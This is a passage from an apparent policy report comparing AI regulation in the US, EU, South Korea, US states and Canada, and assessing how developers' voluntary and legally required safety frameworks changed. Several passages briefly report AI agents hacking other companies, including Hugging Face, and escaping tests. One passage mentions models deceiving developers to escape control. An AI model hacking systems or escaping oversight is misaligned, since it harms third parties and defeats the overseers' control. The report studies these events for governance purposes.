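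The Fable case also showed how little weight a good test result carries. CAISI's parent department imposed the controls on the basis of someone else's report, and its own experts' view of the safeguards seems to have helped end the dispute but not prevent it. The centre's independence is now in doubt as well. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which uses a new name for the centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A developer may be less frank with testers if it thinks their notes go straight to the people who can switch off its model.

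### Four kinds of federal policy, four sensible responses

People often describe all of this as American uncertainty, but a developer had reason to respond differently to each part of it.

| Federal policy | What a developer could predict | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear deregulation (most of 2025) | No new federal duties for now | Build quickly; drop safety work that only a federal law would justify |
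| Reversal between presidents (January 2025) | A duty created by order may end with the presidency | Comply as cheaply as possible; avoid long-term spending on compliance |
| Deadlock over preemption (since 2025) | State laws apply until Congress or a court overrides them | Follow the strictest state; lobby in Washington |
| Discretion without published criteria (since June 2026) | Officials can act at any time, for reasons they may not give | Show officials new models early; agree to requests |

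The last row matches what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer. Both gave the government more access and staff time, and talked publicly about working together. Some of this effort makes models safer and some only makes officials comfortable, but a company that can't see the criteria has no good way to tell which is which. Only rich companies can afford this strategy. OpenAI could keep technical experts in Washington for weeks, but a developer with 40 employees could not.

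The four policies can also undermine one another. Federal officials' promises throughout 2025 not to regulate made the June directive more of a shock, and the directive makes the next promise of light regulation harder to believe. An assurance in an executive order was of little use to Anthropic ten days after the president signed it.

### Does heavy investment refute the theory?

American companies spent heavily on AI throughout this period. In February 2026 Amazon said it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, although the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk a few months earlier. If uncertain policy deters investment, it is unclear why it didn't do so here.

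Competition partly explains the heavy spending, since a developer that waits loses customers to rivals that don't. But under the theory, companies could spend heavily even without a race if they were fairly sure that the rules would be light. In the earlier example, a data centre costs 100 and will be worth 180 under light rules or 60 under strict ones. At even odds, the company should wait. At a 90 per cent chance of light rules, it should build now, because the expected profit is 68, compared with about 65 from waiting. Building becomes the better choice when the chance of light rules exceeds about 85 per cent. Companies that had watched the government revoke Biden's order, publish the Action Plan and sue a state could easily have been that confident.

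The midterm elections of November 2026 offer a rough test of whether investors had been counting on light rules. If they had, a result that made stricter rules more likely should have hurt technology shares. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report a sell-off of $2.5 trillion in the days after the Democrats' victory. This fits the prediction, and the size of the sell-off suggests that investors had bet a lot of money on light rules. But they may also have been reacting to a changed outlook for taxes and data centres, or to policy becoming less predictable as well as stricter. Shen's study of Biden's 2023 order, which found a smaller fall in AI shares, had a similar difficulty in isolating the cause.

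The investment figures are weaker evidence about the June directive, which is the better example of real vagueness, because Anthropic's valuation dates from the month before. The company still went ahead with its plans to go public after the directive, though Bove thought the risk that the government could switch off its models might hurt the offering.

The clearest signs of damage come from customers. A manager at the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that the episode had made security leaders around the world wary of depending on a model that could vanish from the market, and that restoring Fable might not win back their trust. A bank in Frankfurt or Mumbai can't lobby the Commerce Department, and spending on American data centres doesn't help it predict whether the model it buys will still work next month. If such customers turn to suppliers elsewhere, the damage will appear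 in American companies' foreign sales several years from now, not in the 2026 construction figures.

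## Governments that legislated early: the European Union, South Korea and US states

While the US federal government issued promises, reversals and sudden directives, the EU, South Korea and several US states wrote duties into statutes. A statute should be harder to abandon than an executive order or a minister's speech. Some of these laws took effect on schedule, but legislators postponed, weakened or replaced others before anyone had to obey them.

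### What the EU requires of model developers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which was nearly dropped. France had proposed covering such models in 2022, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead. Kraus links the reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French developer whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. The chapter stayed in, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

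All providers of general-purpose models must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training material, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce dangers such as cyber-attacks and loss of control, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order.

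These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and models already on sale at the start have until August 2027 to comply. During that first year the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission's note for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these talks the office's first tool of choice and says they will continue. If the talks fail, the office can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or have a model restricted or recalled.

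The Code of Practice explains how to comply in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but it appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began.

Developers of the largest models therefore knew that rules were coming, when they would start and what the penalties could be. They were less sure what would count as an adequate risk assessment, but they had a year of talks with the regulator to find out.

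### The deadline that moved

The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI ran into more difficulties. They cover systems that help choose job applicants or assess loans, for example, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later.

Companies were supposed to learn the details from technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished, according to European Parliament Research. A company selling recruitment software knew that the software had to be accurate and robust, but not which tests would prove that it was.

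By mid-2025 Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause the AI Act, and more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay. On 4 July 2025 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told reporters there would be no pause and no grace period. Four and a half months later, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

The Commission first proposed that the duties would start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept the final deadlines as fixed dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into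 force, amending the AI Act*).

For eight months, companies had one deadline in the law and a later one in a proposal. Suppose a company could be ready for August 2026, but only by paying a compliance team €100,000 a month from then on. If the postponement passed, it would have paid for 16 months too early, at a cost of €1.6 million. If the postponement failed and the company wasn't ready, it would lose €10 million in sales. On these figures, it should have waited if it thought the chance of a postponement was above 86 per cent. By the spring many companies could reasonably have thought so, and those that followed the politics and waited paid less than those that prepared for the date in the law.

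### Definitions and exemptions

Unclear definitions also caused trouble. Whether AI in a product counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council admitted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus, that their 2024 definition had not given companies "the necessary clarity" to tell. Under the new definition, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Helping users or making a machine run faster doesn't count. Legislators needed two years and a new law to fix the old definition, which was badly written rather than outgrown by the technology.

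The omnibus also moved machinery to a separate set of rules and softened a duty to train staff. But legislators also strengthened the Act. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, and gave the AI Office more power. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, was disappointed that most of those demands remain.

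The delay may have a larger effect on safety through an exemption. If a company lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on sale before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt products. A company whose product would fail the new requirements has a good reason to release it in November 2027, just as the polluting companies in the climate study may have hurried to build before stricter rules arrived. Software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but equipment with a fixed design could keep one for years.

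Another delay is possible, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the duties begin. Companies that remember what happened in 2025 will probably pay more attention to the progress of the standards than to the date in the law.

The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates throughout. They didn't depend on unfinished standards, and they applied to a small group of companies that already had a code to follow. The EU's credibility on frontier models may therefore have suffered less than its record on high-risk systems suggests.

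### Enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, but it now expected companies to have their documents ready. It also asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions.

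On 11 September Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But "fully enforced" was an exaggeration, because the high-risk duties had not begun and the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model by early December.

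The office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI has far more technical staff but no power to compel anyone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission was facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Large fines can make up for some of this. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €10 million by skipping a required evaluation. The maximum fine is €600 million, so even a 2 per cent chance of paying it means an expected loss of €12 million, more than the developer would save. A small team can therefore deter deliberate rule-breaking, but it is much less likely to find a dangerous ability that the developer's own testers have missed.

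### South Korea kept its date and suspended its fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

South Korea's government set the threshold for powerful models by decree, at 10²⁶ training calculations. Developers of models above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's safety duties.

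The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and it applies to only a few breaches, such as ignoring an order to correct a problem. The government also promised that for at least a year it would impose no fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. No developer can have paid a fine yet. A frontier developer that considered only the fine would not spend $10 million on testing to avoid it, but it might still comply to protect its reputation or its relationship with the ministry.

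A grace period on fines probably damages a law's credibility less than postponing its obligations. Korean companies have had legal duties since January 2026, so they have had to read the law and start labelling content. A European company with a high-risk system can wait until late 2027 to act. But Korea has not yet shown that it will penalise anyone, and a second year without fines would suggest to companies that it never will.

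### California's veto and its second attempt

California first tried a demanding bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to have a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down completely, and yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

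Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In a report published in June 2025, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which follows much of their advice. The table compares the vetoed bill and SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act. Some details of SB 53 and the RAISE Act come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals.

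| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 |
| Can a developer release a model it knows to be risky? | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, but it must publish a summary of its risk assessment | Yes, with similar disclosure |
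| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety policy covering how they judge catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide on internal use. They must review the policy every year and publish important changes within 30 days. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own policy, which makes a voluntary commitment binding.

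Developers still choose most of the wording of their safety policies, so SB 53 gives them a reason to promise less or to write less clearly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI called the policy's wording ambiguous and said it had complied. California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 so far. If the state can't enforce an ambiguous policy, some of the vagueness that a statute removes from government policy will return in company policies.

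The maximum penalty is also low for companies of this size. A developer that saved $10 million by skipping a promised test would lose money overall only if the state could prove more than ten violations.

Newsom's year of waiting is close to what the theory of option value recommends. He rejected SB 1047's design, gave his reasons, named people to study the alternatives and signed a different law the following year. That law left out SB 1047's audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the delay left California's large developers without such a law for a year. Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have prevented any harm in that time.

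### New York copied, Colorado retreated

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. The June version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

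New York's law still goes further than California's in some respects. Large developers will have to file information about their ownership with the state, and officials can write detailed rules. Illinois lawmakers then passed SB 315 in 2026, which adds independent audits. SB 53 has become a template, so a developer can guess most of what the next state will require. Complying with several state laws therefore costs frontier developers less than it would if the laws had little in common, though each state can still add duties of its own.

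Colorado legislated before California, in May 2024, but its law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care, but imposed no specific duties on companies for training frontier models. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it, and by 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as Kraus notes.

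Colorado's law was due to start in February 2026. In August 2025 lawmakers moved the date to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027, so no company ever had to comply with the original. As with India's permission rule, companies that prepared early wasted money and would have lost nothing by waiting, even though Colorado had passed a full statute with a start date almost two years away.

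### Canada promised a law and never passed one

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill included fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. It applied to "high-impact" systems but left the definition to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether they might face these fines. The government said the regulations would not take effect before 2025.

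The government proposed major changes in late 2023, including duties for general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed. A voluntary code from 2023, which the government had intended as a stopgap, remained in place. The next government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

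Canada gave companies more detail than Britain did, but the result was similar. A published bill makes a promise of rules more believable only while it seems likely to pass. After two and a half years, companies had learned that the Canadian government could not get its AI bill through Parliament.

### Do early laws aim at yesterday's technology?

Critics of early legislation argue that it regulates the technology lawmakers knew when they wrote it. The EU's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which became the main subject of the debate within two years. In 2026 the problem was AI agents that escaped from tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned how far the Commission's powers over such incidents extend. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and an agent in an internal test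 may run on a model that nobody can buy yet. But developers must notify the Commission while they are still building one of the most advanced models, so some duties start before release.

Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but far below the Californian and Korean thresholds and barely above the EU's.

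Defenders of early laws reply that narrow transparency duties last longer because they don't depend on predicting what will go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This supports the defenders' argument, because the duty to report serious incidents covered the hack even though legislators in 2021 were not thinking about agents breaking out of tests.

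A transparency duty can still be too narrow. Under the state laws, most types of "critical safety incident" must involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A developer might therefore not have to tell California about an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. The federal draft would remove the requirement for actual harm, but it would also remove the deception category.

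How well a law keeps up with technology also depends on who can update it. The Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act of Parliament. In California, officials review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but the legislature must adopt them. New York's officials can write rules themselves. The more freedom officials have to revise a definition, the less a developer can rely on it, although the developer at least knows who will decide.

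The omnibus supports the critics less than it first appears to. The main reasons given for it were late standards and member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. Much of the trouble came from ambitious rules that depended on standards bodies and governments finishing their work on time. The rules for the newest technology, general-purpose models, changed least, and the new ban on fake intimate images extended the Act to a harm that had grown since 2024.

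### Which commitments held

| Law | Did the start date hold? | What changed | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | Little | Information requests to more than 30 companies; inquiries into two developers |
| EU, high-risk systems | No: 12 to 16 months late | Some definitions and duties narrowed | Duties not yet in force |
| South Korea | Yes | Fines suspended for at least a year | No fines |
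| California, SB 53 | Yes | Little since signature | No known penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Too early to say | Release ban removed and penalties cut by nine-tenths | Not yet in force |
| Colorado | No: postponed, then replaced | Most of the original law | Original never in force |
| Canada | No law passed | Bill lapsed | None |

The laws that took effect on schedule mostly required a few large companies to assess, document and report risks. Those companies could do this without waiting for a standards body or a new national authority. The measures that legislators dropped or delayed tended to cover many more companies, as in Colorado, or to restrict what developers could release, as in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. The main exception is the EU's rules for AI models, which took effect on time even though they include large fines and a power to recall models.

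These successes are limited evidence about safety, because legislators kept the duties that drew the least opposition, and developers have least reason to oppose duties they already meet. A law that survives for that reason is credible but may change little. The AI Office's inquiries are a better test because they could require two leading developers to do something they would not have chosen to do. South Korea can impose fines from 22 January 2027, three weeks after the New York and Colorado laws take effect.

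## What AI developers did under vague and under binding rules

Many of the companies these laws cover had already made similar promises voluntarily, at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers have since checked whether the companies kept those promises, so it is possible to compare how the same developers behaved with and without a law.

### What became of the White House promises

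*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had kept that part of its promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

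The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73 and Apple 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Part of this gap probably exists because some of the promises make sense only for companies that train large models, which several of the ten mostly don't do.

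Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent, but it doesn't fit the individual scores they describe.) Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through their testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

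A company scored zero if it published too little evidence, even if it had done the work. Companies have good reasons to keep security details from thieves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The low score for rewards is harder to excuse, because people have to know about a reward before it can encourage them to send reports.

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. The commitment on protecting children was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got a point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there.

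The audit also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, since it has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. Every company described what its models could do, for example, but customers would have wanted that anyway. Voluntary promises also weren't the only policy in place, because President Biden's reporting order was in force for 14 of the 17 months between the first signatures and the end of the audit, although it covered only the very largest models.

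### A promise with a deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. They promised to publish a frontier safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the threshold.

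METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the evaluator compiled soon after the deadline, allows this breakdown:

| What the signatory published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A frontier safety policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

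The deadline seems to have mattered. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with such a policy in September 2024, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve the following May. Several of the new policies came out in the days before the Paris summit. But nobody penalised the companies that missed the date, and they hadn't caught up by December, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve.

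Publishing something on time did not by itself fulfill the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met it. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and the median company 18. A company that copied the best parts of all its rivals' policies would have scored 54. Much of the shortfall was therefore not due to a lack of known methods.

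Most of the policies explained fairly well how the company would decide whether to release a model, but were much weaker on what would count as too dangerous. None defined acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The benchmark was deliberately demanding, since it drew on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the policy that came third. Still, the results fit the commitments made in Seoul, which set a precise date but left most of the content to the companies. The companies mostly published their policies on time, but the policies were vague.

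### How the policies changed

Developers soon began to revise these documents. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

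Those conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Suppose its policy calls for safeguards that stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 70 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that people who want dangerous help will use the other model anyway, so the overall risk has hardly changed. If several developers reason like this, their safeguards will all weaken towards the level of the least careful developer.

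Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025, when it allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors had already released. According to Stelling and colleagues, it also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and dropped a benchmark set at twice the earlier rate of AI progress. But the same revision covered more risks, including manipulation and models that resist human control.

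xAI's revision is harder to defend. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final version, in August, contained neither the thresholds nor the commitment. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

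### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It replaced that language on 24 February 2026 and explained why (Anthropic, 2026).

One problem was that risk was hard to measure. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies in real laboratories were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its evidence was too ambiguous for that.

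Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly in an "anti-regulatory political climate" and that it could not meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. An executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

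This is some of the most direct evidence that government inaction weakened a developer's safety policy. Anthropic had written the pledge expecting others to join it before the most demanding parts took effect. But the company has an obvious reason to blame governments and rivals for its own retreat. The evidence also doesn't single out vagueness as the cause, because a clear refusal to regulate would have left Anthropic just as alone.

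The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second also allowed it when any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also note Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave a company reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could halt development.

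Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In May 2025 it had introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, including better classifiers, because its policy required them. This voluntary commitment did lead to safety work, at what Anthropic called a reasonable cost. The new policy removed promises about more powerful models, which would have cost much more to keep. Anthropic instead promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in narrow circumstances.

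The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by citing what competitors might do.

### What binding rules added

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still had to comply with the Act, and they had to show compliance another way for the chapters they had not signed.

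Mistral voluntarily promised a safety policy at Seoul but never published one. It later signed the code, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to give a safety framework to the AI Office. If Mistral's models are in that category, the law should have made it submit a framework, but the public can't check because the full document goes to the regulator.

California's SB 53 requires publication, so outsiders can compare a legal document with a voluntary one. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both the Californian law and the EU code. It differs from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 in several ways:

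| Subject | Voluntary framework (2025) | Legal framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Left to other company policies | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; deception and autonomy mostly topics for research | Three tiers of risk, also mostly exploratory |
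| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A topic for research | Included, with priority still on biological and chemical weapons |

The laws therefore made OpenAI cover more dangers and count much smaller disasters. They also brought manipulation back into a formal safety document 13 months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. But covering more risks does not necessarily mean better protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the company is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation and prefers to monitor it after release.

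The framework also states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Unlike the April 2025 clause, that passage makes no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but a regulator can now ask how it decided.

In other respects, developers commit to less in the legal documents than in the voluntary ones. OpenAI describes its new framework as meeting baseline legal requirements and says its voluntary policy includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the older voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

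OpenAI says it keeps two documents because the laws use different definitions and thresholds from its own. Separate documents also have a legal advantage. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would put only what the law requires in that framework and keep the ambitious goals in a document the state may not be able to enforce. If other developers do the same, SB 53 will make only their least demanding promises binding.

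SB 53 also gives the state no routine way to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law is most useful for making reluctant companies disclose what careful ones already publish. Its findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), state that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently.

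The laws also make it harder to tell what is voluntary. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new risk reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 and the EU code require in reports. Anthropic goes beyond the laws by publishing its reports, with some redactions, but it would have had to do much of the work of writing them anyway.

### What the company grades can and can't tell

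The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies in the summer of 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for plans to keep control of very powerful AI was a D+, according to the institute's summary.

Mistral came last, which the institute found striking for a company based in the EU. This is weak evidence that early legislation does little for safety, because the index used information only up to 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could fine anyone. The index also relies on published documents and a survey of the companies, and companies get no credit for a framework that only a regulator has seen. They do get some credit for operating under strict laws, since the institute says that the grades of Chinese companies without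 published frameworks largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Even the companies that the institute graded best still publish little about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that Google and OpenAI, among others, disclosed none of the basic facts it covers about their models, such as size and design. The EU's documentation duties had begun four months earlier, but they mostly require developers to inform officials and business customers rather than the public.

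Different graders also disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of safety policies, where Meta was more explicit, while AI Lab Watch also considered research and other conduct. A government that used one of these scores to decide which company to trust could easily pick the one with the better-written safety policy.

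Grading a company's written policy cannot replace an inspection. xAI's policy committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A grader who read only the policy would have given xAI credit. A grader could also underrate a careful company, because it may write little down, especially where written promises can lead to fines. Anthropic and G42 have promised regular outside reviews of whether they follow their policies, but Anthropic's reviewers check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards work.

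### Developers who ask for rules

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development across the industry. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, or for any particular law. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

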